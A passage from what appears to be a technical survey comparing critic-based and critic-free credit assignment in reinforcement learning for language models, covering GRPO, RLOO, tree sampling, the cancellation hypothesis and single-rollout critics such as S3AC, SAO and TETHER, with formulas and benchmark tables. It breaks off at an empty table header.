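The estimates are most precise near the prompt, where many responses share a segment. A final segment belongs to only one response, so its estimated value is that response's outcome. Also, 216 responses to one question can dominate a batch, so Guo and colleagues spread them over eight iterations, which means training on slightly outdated responses.

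They compared SPO-tree with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, in percent of 500 MATH problems solved.

| Token limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead shrinks from 11.6 points at the tightest limit to 0.8 at the loosest. SPO-tree seems to have taught the model mainly to reach its answers in fewer tokens, and much less to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

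*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grows a tree from complete responses. It samples six responses to each prompt, finds the two least likely tokens in each response, and samples two new continuations from just before each of those tokens. This yields 30 responses using about as many tokens as 16 independent ones. With a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for independent responses. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 points. The tree runs trained on almost twice as many responses, so better credit assignment may explain only part of the gain. Each step's value is also estimated from at most five responses, and an estimate from three has a standard error of up to 0.29.

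Trees also suit agents, because an agent's turns are natural places to branch. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that a new branch uses half as much of the budget as a full attempt, since a random branching point is on average halfway through. *R²-Searcher* (2026), which trains agents that use a search tool, estimates that branching yields about 1.5 times as many complete attempts for the same budget. However, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that attempts with a shared beginning explore fewer different approaches.

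The simplest tree branches only once, between the reasoning and the final answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, sample several answers for each chain of reasoning, or "thought", and score the thought by their average reward. They show why more thoughts can't replace more answers. Let $\sigma_R^2$ be the variance of the reward among answers to one thought, $\sigma_\pi^2$ the variance of the true values of different thoughts, and $M$ the number of answers per thought. As the number of thoughts grows, the noise variance of a thought's normalised advantage approaches

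$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{M \sigma_\pi^2},$$

in a first-order approximation. Extra thoughts make the baseline more accurate, but the score of each thought still depends on its own $M$ answers.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, sampling four thoughts with four answers each matched or slightly beat sampling 16 thoughts with one answer each, and used much less computation. This branching assigns a single advantage to the whole reasoning, and it helps only if the answer can still vary once the reasoning is finished. A model that works out its answer in the reasoning would give nearly the same answer every time.

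### Responses of tens of thousands of tokens

Sampling at every step becomes very expensive as responses get longer, because both the number of boundaries and the length of each continuation grow. With a boundary every $c$ tokens, a response of $T$ tokens needs about

$$\frac{T}{c} \times K \times \frac{T}{2} = \frac{K T^2}{2c}$$

extra tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the sampling. For a response of 20,000 tokens with $K = 9$ and a boundary every 100 tokens, this is 18 million tokens. At 30,000 tokens per second, a batch of 512 such responses would need about 85 hours of extra sampling, compared with six minutes to generate the responses themselves. Using only eight evenly spaced boundaries would cut the extra sampling to just under four hours, but each advantage would then cover 2,500 tokens.

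Guo and colleagues call VinePPO impractical for long reasoning and leave it out of their comparison on the reasoning model, but their training has a limit of 4,096 tokens. Hou and colleagues allow up to 8,192. Even occasional measurements take a lot of computation at that length. *TPPO* sampled about 5.9 million continuations to check two critics at five checkpoints each.

Hista, a method by Chen and colleagues, avoids new continuations by reusing the responses that a group-based method already samples. It summarises the policy's hidden states at points along each response. To value a partial response, it finds the most similar points in the responses to the same prompt and averages their final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. In the benchmark above, its error was 0.145 on mathematics and 0.119 on programming, about the same as that of an estimate from two fresh continuations.

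The effect on training was smaller. Adding Hista to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changed average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by −0.4 to +2.3 points across nine base models. If the matches include other points in the same response, the response's own reward enters its baseline, which biases the policy gradient and makes the advantages too small.

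## Group baselines and training without a critic

Sampling fresh continuations gives better values than most critics, but the extra text grows with the square of the response length. A group baseline needs no extra text. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the training system subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. This average estimates the value only at the start of the response, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Two papers from early 2024 brought the standard versions of this method to language model training, and within about a year much of the field had stopped training critics.

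### RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the others in its group. If the policy writes $K$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The baseline $b_i$ leaves out the response's own reward, so it does not depend on any token in that response, which keeps the policy gradient unbiased. The estimator dates from 2019, and *Back to Basics* brought it to RLHF.

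GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} R_j.$$

GRPO then uses this number as the advantage of every token in PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

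| Method | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 1 | −0.33 |
| Group mean subtracted | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The top two rows differ only by a constant factor. The group mean includes the response's own reward with weight $1/K$, so $\bar R = \frac{1}{K}R_i + \frac{K-1}{K}b_i$, and therefore

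$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

Including a response's own reward in its baseline normally biases the policy gradient, but Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the bias here only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 3/4 with four responses. A slightly higher learning rate would undo the shrinkage.

The figures in the last row use a standard deviation of 0.433, which comes from dividing the sum of squared differences from the mean by $K$. *Li2SAO* (2026) divides by $K-1$ instead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

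Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts, because the divisor differs between them. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If one of the 64 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.124, and the division raises the correct response's advantage from 0.98 to 7.9. If half are correct, the advantage rises only from 0.5 to 1. Without the division, prompts that the policy solves about half the time have the largest squared advantages. The division makes the squared advantages in each group add up to $K$, unless all the group's rewards are equal, so very easy and very hard prompts gain influence.

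### A critic that knows only difficulty

A critic that has learned only how hard each prompt is outputs the policy's success rate on the prompt, $V(x)$, at every token. At $\lambda = 1$, every token therefore has the advantage $R - V(x)$. If the policy solves a prompt a quarter of the time, the advantage is 0.75 in a correct response and −0.25 in a wrong one, as in the second row of the table.

The leave-one-out baseline averages to $V(x)$, so a group of $K$ responses estimates by sampling what a critic learns to predict. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the baseline has variance $p(1-p)/(K-1)$, so the expected squared advantage is $K/(K-1)$ times its value with an exact $V(x)$. That is a third more with four responses, 14% more with eight and less than 2% more with 64. A real critic also has errors in its estimates of prompt difficulty, which can easily be larger than the group's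 sampling error.

The critics tested so far got much of their explained variance from prompt difficulty, so replacing them with a group mean did little harm. SPPO fits this account, since it learns one baseline per prompt and scored about the same as GRPO.

The equivalence breaks down when $\lambda$ is below 1. If the critic predicts the same value $v$ at every token, all its temporal-difference residuals are zero except the last, and the advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is

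$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}\,(R - v).$$

A critic that predicts only prompt difficulty is therefore nearly as good as a group baseline at $\lambda = 1$, but much worse at the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, where early tokens of a long response get almost no credit.

### How the field dropped the critic

*Back to Basics* argued against using a critic in RLHF. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Reinforcement learning traditionally uses a critic to reduce gradient noise, which is very high when a policy starts from random weights. A pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position, so the paper argued that noise is a smaller problem and that reducing it does not justify the critic's bias.

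The paper tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by setting PPO's $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$. The paper then compared complete methods. Each figure is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
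| Policy gradient with a critic at λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The critic at $\lambda = 1$ did slightly worse than a running average, which is a single number for all prompts, so these critics evidently contributed very little. The gap between PPO and RLOO is harder to interpret because RLOO trained on several responses per prompt and the PPO run on Llama seems to have failed, since its answers averaged 16.5 tokens against about 60 for RLOO. Yuan and colleagues later saw a similar collapse in length and traced it to the critic's starting weights. The answers in these experiments were also far shorter than today's reasoning responses, and Venkatraman and colleagues have since found that a $\lambda$ just below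 1 works better than 1 on long responses.

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because a critic is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward. With GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. These gains show that GRPO works, but not how it compares with training a critic.

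According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), Lambert and colleagues used PPO with a critic when they introduced RLVR. GRPO then spread with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in *Nature* about a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The paper includes a small direct comparison of GRPO and PPO on MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$, the only two settings tested.

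A critic that had learned mainly prompt difficulty would produce the same pattern, since it would nearly match a group baseline at λ = 1 and give early tokens little credit at λ = 0.95. The paper used GRPO because PPO needs tuning and a second large model, and did not conclude that GRPO learns better than a well-tuned PPO.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that long reasoning makes values harder to predict, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. This is true, but it makes critics less useful only in some cases. The value already accounts for later revisions, so a mistake that the model usually corrects barely lowers it and deserves little blame. But some mistakes go uncorrected, such as the false claim about $\sin^2 x = 0$ in the section on sampled continuations. A critic that recognised these would be very useful, however much the model revises elsewhere.

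Another of the paper's objections is that PPO's KL penalty can discourage long responses because it is traditionally part of the reward at each token, while GRPO puts the penalty in the loss. But PPO can also put the penalty in the loss, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did. In 2026 experiments with better critics, GenAC and TPPO both scored higher than GRPO.

### How uniform credit reaches individual tokens

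GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet it teaches models to reason well, partly because the policy gradient averages over many responses. In the example from the first section, the policy writes token X 75% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time. It writes Y the other 25% of the time and then succeeds 40% of the time. The baseline is 0.7, so each token in a correct response has weight 0.3 and each token in a wrong one has weight −0.7.

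Among 100 responses, X appears in 60 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, for a total weight of $60 \times 0.3 - 15 \times 0.7 = 7.5$. Y appears in 10 correct and 15 wrong ones, for a total of −7.5. Dividing each total by the number of appearances gives 0.1 and −0.3, the true advantages of X and Y. A token that appeared in all 100 responses would have a total weight of zero.

This calculation needs many responses that pass through the same state, but real responses to one prompt diverge early. Credit can still average out if an update at one position also changes the probabilities at similar positions in other responses. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (May 2026) examines this effect and first measures every token's log-probability before and after a single GRPO update. The log-probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage,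 and the shares of tokens that became more and less likely were almost the same in correct and wrong responses. This pattern largely disappeared when training used only the correct responses.

A first-order approximation shows where the opposite movements come from. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, $A_k$ for the advantage that token $k$ inherits from its response, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $N$ for the number of tokens in the batch. One gradient step changes token $j$ by

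$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, g_j^\top g_k\Big).$$

The first term comes from the token's own advantage, and the sum comes from every other token in the batch. To determine which other tokens matter, the paper considers only the gradient of the model's last layer, where $g_j^\top g_k$ is the similarity of the two hidden states multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. For two different tokens, this factor is usually close to zero. For two occurrences of the same token, sampled with probabilities $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, it is roughly $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, which is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 if both are 0.99. Tokens therefore influence each other mainly when they are identical and the model was unsure about both.

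The hypothesis is that updates to such tokens cancel when the token appears in both correct and wrong responses. In the group of four, with advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and with all copies of a token influencing each other equally, the total weights are:

| Responses that contain the token | Total weight |
|---|---|
| All four | 0 |
| Only the correct one | 0.75 |
| The correct one and one wrong one | 0.5 |
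| Two wrong ones | −0.5 |

If a token appears in the correct response and in one wrong response, both copies become more likely, even though the wrong response has a negative advantage. Boilerplate that appears in every response has a total weight of zero. In general, the total weight on any token or feature is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and how often it appears in each response, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

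### Tests of the cancellation hypothesis

The researchers removed selected tokens from the loss and measured how the update to a candidate token changed. Removing random tokens lowered the candidate's probability about half the time, as expected by chance. Removing identical tokens that the model had also been unsure about lowered it 75% of the time, and removing tokens that met only one of these conditions lowered it 66% or 43% of the time. The tests used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the optimizer used in ordinary training, mostly discards the size of the gradient. The results confirm which tokens influence each other, but the strength of that influence could differ in a full Adam run.

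The paper also compared a normal GRPO update with one that used only the correct responses, starting from the same model and the same batch. The correct-only update mostly boosted formatting and template tokens. GRPO shifted the boost towards nouns, verbs and words that link steps of reasoning.

A further test asks whether the boosted tokens really are better choices. For each sampled token, the researchers generated 256 continuations that start after it and 256 that start just before it. If the average rewards are $\bar R_{\text{after}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{before}}$, and the policy wrote the token with probability $p$, the counterfactual token value is

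$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\bar R_{\text{after}} - \bar R_{\text{before}}}{1 - p}.$$

This rearranges the paper's advantage formula from the section on sampled continuations and estimates how much better the token is than the alternatives the policy might have written.

Tokens that GRPO boosted had higher values on average than those it suppressed, in both correct and wrong responses. The gap was largest among the 40% of tokens where the model's predictions were most uncertain, and it grew with the batch size and the number of responses per prompt.

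The gap is small, however, on the order of thousandths of the reward in the experiments that varied batch size. The sampling error for a single token can exceed 0.044, so only averages over many tokens can reveal such a gap. Any policy gradient that works should also favour better tokens on average, so the gap supports the claim that GRPO assigns credit to tokens but is weaker evidence that cancellation is the reason.

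Changing how batches are split gives more direct evidence. Each batch has eight responses to each of 128 prompts, divided into four mini-batches of 256 responses. With a random split, a response shares its mini-batch with fewer than two of its seven siblings on average, and the policy changes before the others are used. When the researchers put correct and wrong responses in separate mini-batches, performance dropped sharply. They also tried two changes that should help cancellation, keeping all responses to a prompt together and balancing correct and wrong responses in each update. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

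| Model | GRPO | Prompts kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The paper reports 42.4 for balanced rewards on the 7B model, but its six scores average 40.5. Both changes helped every model. The gains were largest on the 7B model, whose GRPO baseline collapsed during training, while the gain on the 4B model was under two points. Balancing also discards some responses, so it changes which examples the policy learns from as well as how their contributions cancel.

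Even if cancellation works as described, it assigns credit crudely. It groups tokens by identity and by similarity of hidden states, so it can raise the probability of a word in a flawed argument because the same word appeared in a sound one. The paper's experiments cover only mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1.

### A different baseline at each position

In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive a group baseline that varies with token position and needs no critic. Responses with larger gradients add more noise to the update, and the baseline that minimises this noise is an average of the rewards that gives those responses more weight. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, if the correct response has twice the weight of each wrong one, the baseline rises from the plain average of 0.25 to 0.4.

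Measuring every token's gradient would need a separate backward pass for each one. The method therefore estimates the squared gradient of token $y_j$ from the model's predicted probabilities:

$$\hat w_j = 1 - 2\pi(y_j) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The estimate is 0 for a token the model was certain about and 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens. It is 1.62 if the model picks a token with probability 0.1 over one with probability 0.9. Adding these estimates up to position $t$ gives the response's weight $\hat W_t^{(i)}$, and the baseline at that position is

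$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, \hat W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i \hat W_t^{(i)}}.$$

Li, Xu and colleagues trained with groups of 16 responses and report each method's peak scores as percentages. In the runs with a Python tool, the model could write and execute code for up to five turns.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B: AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5-7B with Python: AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B with Python: AMC 2023 |
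|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.35 | 80.86 | 27.60 | 59.45 |
| RLOO | 28.96 | 74.53 | 25.00 | 62.42 |
| Optimal token baseline | 37.29 | 85.08 | 41.46 | 79.45 |

The baseline also did about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, and using 4 cut the tokens needed for training by about two thirds. Gradients with the baseline stayed stable in runs where GRPO's gradients surged and its scores collapsed. Avoiding collapse may explain much of the baseline's lead, particularly in the runs with a Python tool. GRPO and RLOO differ only in how they scale each group's advantages, yet their AMC scores differed by 6 points in the 8B runs, so single comparisons on these benchmarks are not very precise.

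This baseline reduces noise but does not help locate mistakes. All responses in the group share the same baseline at a given position, so two wrong responses have the same advantage there even if only one has made an error yet. The practical version is also biased. Unlike GRPO's bias, this one is not a constant factor like $(K-1)/K$, because each response's own reward enters the baseline with a weight that depends on the response's tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues consider this bias negligible because it shrinks as the group grows, but it is largest in the small groups that make the method attractive.

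### What a group baseline costs

The most obvious drawback of training without a critic is that it punishes correct steps in failed answers. If a response has 2,000 tokens of sound algebra and one sign error, every token gets the same negative advantage. The same kinds of steps get positive advantages in successful responses, so the penalties cancel on average, but they add noise in any one batch.

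*Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma et al., 2026) argues that a group of responses mainly serves to prevent false penalties on correct tokens, and that estimating a baseline is secondary. For example, if the policy fails a prompt every time, a group baseline gives every token an advantage of zero, but a running average of 0.5 over all prompts would give every token −0.5, including the correct ones. The paper's remedy, negative token filtering, makes training stable with a single response per prompt.

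The same zero advantages waste computation. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) focuses on hard prompts, where no response in the group succeeds, and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) on easy ones, where all of them do. In both cases the policy generates a full group of responses and learns nothing from them. Larger groups make this rarer, but they reduce the number of prompts if the number of responses per batch is fixed. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 halves the number of prompts, and Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that it lowers the baseline's largest standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13.

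A group baseline also can't be computed until the group's slowest response finishes, because it needs every reward. If 5% of responses run to the length limit, about a third of groups of 8 contain at least one such response, as do 56% of groups of 16 and 96% of groups of 64. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating while new responses are generated, so finished responses go out of date during the wait. A critic can compute advantages for each response as soon as it ends.

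Outside language models, removing the critic can hurt performance much more. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO on classical control tasks, such as simulated robots, and found that baselines without a critic could not match PPO on long tasks. They worked better on tasks where failing attempts end early, which separates good attempts from bad ones. HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes never end early, lacks this signal. Part of the gap may come from the grouping, because the paper's groups mixed episodes that may have had little in common, whereas a language model's groups contain answers to the same prompt.

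## Critics against group baselines in recent training runs

The wait for the slowest response in a group is worst when developers train agents, because attempts at the same task vary widely in length. One attempt at a coding task may take ten commands and another three hundred. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) simulated a group in which most attempts finished within 133 seconds but the slowest took 508. In asynchronous training, a longer wait also leaves the finished attempts further out of date.

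Developers can avoid the wait by sampling one response per prompt, known as a single rollout. Some settings, such as learning from live users, allow only one attempt per prompt. A single response has no group to supply its baseline, so the baseline must come from other prompts, earlier attempts at the same prompt, or a critic. This need is a main reason critics returned in 2026.

### Single rollouts without a critic

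The simplest substitute is the average reward of the whole batch, in which every response answers a different prompt. REINFORCE++, a method from 2025, subtracts this average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because the average doesn't account for prompt difficulty, the advantages are noisier than with a per-prompt baseline. If the policy solves half the prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, the advantages have a variance of 0.25 before scaling, compared with 0.0475 when each prompt's own success rate is the baseline.

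Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, keep the batch average, drop the division and change the rest of the loss. For a batch of $B$ responses, the policy maximises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{m_i\,(R_i - \bar R)}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the batch average, $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the older policy that generated it. The ratio corrects for how the policy has changed since then. The factor $m_i$ is 1 unless the probabilities of the response's tokens have changed too much on average, in which case it is 0 and the whole response is removed.

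Dividing by $T_i$ matters because failed responses are often longer. Suppose half the responses are correct with 1,000 tokens each and half are wrong with 3,000. Their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so if every token had equal weight, the total penalty would be three times the total reward. Hu and colleagues tried equal token weights partway through a run with a 7-billion-parameter model that could use Python. Within about 150 updates, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

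They also tested the batch average against a group baseline under the same loss, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each update used 128 prompts with one response each for the batch average, or 32 prompts with four responses each for the group baseline. The batch-average run was ahead by 0.43 points on average over 30 evaluations, but the group run was ahead by 0.22 over the last seven. Both gaps are smaller than the usual change between neighbouring checkpoints. However, the training set contained only problems that the initial model solved 20% to 80% of the time, which limits the differences in difficulty and so favours a baseline that ignores them.

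After 800 updates of a 30-billion-parameter model with a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO stopped calling the tool altogether. Most of these gains probably come from the loss rather than from single rollouts, since a group baseline did as well as the batch average when both used the same loss.

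Xu and Ding replace the group with a record of each prompt's past results. For every prompt, their method stores a weighted count of successes, $\alpha$, and of failures, $\beta$. After a new result $r$ of 0 or 1, it updates them:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The factor $\rho$ is smaller when the policy changes more between attempts, so old results lose weight faster. If both counts are 4 and $\rho$ is 0.9, a success raises the estimate $\hat v$ from 0.5 to 0.56. The baseline for each response is the estimate from before that response, so it does not depend on the response's own reward.

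With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 56.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. The gap was wider with majority voting over 32 answers, at 63.8% against 60.4%. The method also sampled prompts of medium difficulty more often, which may account for some of the gain. The record is initialised from eight responses to each prompt and is useful only if prompts recur during training.

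### S3AC against critic-free methods

*S3AC* gives the broadest comparison of critics with critic-free training. It uses the pretraining and initialisation changes from the section on long responses. The paper compares its method with GRPO-X, a strengthened version of GRPO, when training on groups of rollouts, and with REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE when training on single rollouts. The table gives average scores over each model's benchmarks, which cover mathematics for the small models and mathematics, science and image questions for the large ones.

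| Model | Responses per prompt | S3AC | Critic-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397B | 8 | 87.3 | GRPO-X 85.1 |
| 35B | 8 | 80.5 | GRPO-X 76.4 |
| 35B | 1 | 80.9 | REINFORCE++ 70.4, FlashREINFORCE 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 43.3 | GRPO-X 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 43.0 | REINFORCE++ 40.4, FlashREINFORCE 36.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 31.4 | GRPO-X 29.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 29.8 | REINFORCE++ 25.0, FlashREINFORCE 30.4 |

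The critic led on every benchmark for the 35B and 397B models when both methods used groups. The small models gained less, and FlashREINFORCE slightly beat the critic on R1-Distill-1.5B.

The largest gaps are in the 35B single-rollout runs, where both critic-free methods improved at first and then declined. REINFORCE++ ended with an average reward of −0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6% of answers correct. FlashREINFORCE drifted towards short responses. The 35B scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out these declines and understate the final gaps between runs.

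The critic's lead at 35B comes partly from prompt sampling, because S3AC's main runs also used the critic to choose prompts, through DAPS. With uniform sampling, the lead over GRPO-X falls from 4.1 points to 2.6. The single-rollout run with uniform sampling still beat REINFORCE++ by 4 points, although it used half as many responses per batch as the main runs. The 397B runs did not use the critic to choose prompts, so their 2.2-point gap is a cleaner measure of what a critic adds to groups.

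The FlashREINFORCE baseline also seems weak. On the four Qwen2.5-Math benchmarks that both papers grade in comparable ways, FlashREINFORCE averages 36.7 in S3AC's run and 41.8 in the original run by Hu and colleagues. S3AC's single-rollout run averages 43.6, so the critic's lead is 1.8 points over the original run, compared with 6.9 over S3AC's run of the baseline. The update schedule may explain the weak result, since S3AC's standard setup makes eight successive updates on each batch, and Hu and colleagues found that one update per fresh batch worked better.

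Prompt difficulty may also explain why FlashREINFORCE did well on one small model but badly at 35B. The small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, trained on the same medium-difficulty problems that Hu and colleagues used in their test. The 35B model trained on a mixture of mathematics, physics, chemistry and instruction following, where difficulty probably varies much more, and a batch average cannot account for that variation.

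*S3AC* does not measure how much results vary between training seeds, and it includes no agent tasks. Its critic adds 27% to 40% to the time per policy update, so a comparison at equal training time would be less favourable to the critic.

### Critics for long agent runs

Two related papers describe training agents with critics and single rollouts. In one, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) used their method, SAO, to train a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool and, separately, on software engineering.

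SAO's critic takes two updates for every policy update, and its attention layers stay frozen because training them made its gradients much larger. When a tool returns output in the middle of a response, the advantage calculation skips that output because the policy did not write it. The change in value at the last token of an action is the value at the start of the policy's next action minus the value at that last token, so a surprising tool result still affects the action's credit.

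SAO compares each token's probability under the current policy with the probability recorded when the response was written, and removes the token if it has changed too much. In the mathematics runs, it keeps a token only if the ratio of new to old probability is between 0.7 and 6. GRPO can use the same filter, so Hou and colleagues tested GRPO with and without it.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
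|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | n/a |
| GRPO with the token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores come from before the collapse. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the token filter raises GRPO's score by 12 points on average, and SAO scores another 4 points higher. Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO therefore comes from the token filter rather than the critic.

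A more direct test replaced SAO's critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. The model then scored 79.8 on AIME 2025 and 55.3 on BeyondAIME, about the same as before reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that SAO needs its critic, though the substitute was cruder than the record that Xu and Ding keep.

Hou and colleagues also simulated a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. The critic adapted to each change faster than a running average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference.

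*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that run out of room in their context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. When little room remains, the policy writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that summary. The final reward trains the policy both to do the task and to write the summaries. Since each summary keeps different information, two attempts at the same task continue from different states, and a critic can give those states different values.

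An experiment compared CompactionRL with SUPO, a method based on GRPO that gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. Both started from a 106-billion-parameter model.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL without equal token weights | 60.0 | 21.3 |

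CompactionRL trained with a critic and still used fewer GPU-hours than SUPO (1,472 against 1,600) for almost the same number of attempts. Its gain over SUPO also depends on weighting all tokens equally. In the last row, where each segment counts equally whatever its length, CompactionRL does no better than SUPO.

Equal token weights helped here but destabilised FlashREINFORCE, and the critic may be the reason. An accurate critic's advantages average zero at every position because it predicts low returns for long attempts that are going badly, so long failures do not lower the probability of text in general. A batch-average baseline instead gives every token of a long failure the full penalty.

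The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used both SAO and CompactionRL in training it. This shows that single-rollout critics are practical at that scale, but neither paper compares them with a critic-free method on a model that large.

### Mixing a critic with the group mean

Developers who can afford groups do not have to choose one baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues designed TETHER to start from the group mean and move towards the critic as it improves. For token $t$ of response $i$, the baseline is

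$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, \hat V(s_{i,t}),$$

where $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, TETHER finds the weight that would have predicted that batch's returns with the least squared error, which is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_{i,t} \big(R_i - b_i^{\text{LOO}}\big)\big(\hat V(s_{i,t}) - b_i^{\text{LOO}}\big)}{\sum_{i,t} \big(\hat V(s_{i,t}) - b_i^{\text{LOO}}\big)^2}.$$

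The weight rises when the critic's predictions differ from the group mean in the same direction as the outcomes. To smooth out noise, TETHER moves $\rho$ only 5% of the way towards each new estimate and uses the result for the next batch.

The weight must come from earlier batches, because otherwise each return would pull the baseline towards itself and bias the gradient. Suppose a batch had a single token, with a group mean of 0.5 and a critic value of 0.75. If the return were 1, the fitted weight would be 2, which makes the baseline 1 and the advantage 0. If the return were 0, the weight would be −2 and the advantage would again be 0, so the policy would learn nothing in either case. The bias would be much weaker in real batches, which contain many thousands of tokens.

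Venkatraman and colleagues compared TETHER with the plain critic and the group mean using 4-billion-parameter models and two or three seeds per task.

| Task | TETHER against the critic alone | TETHER against the group mean |
|---|---|---|
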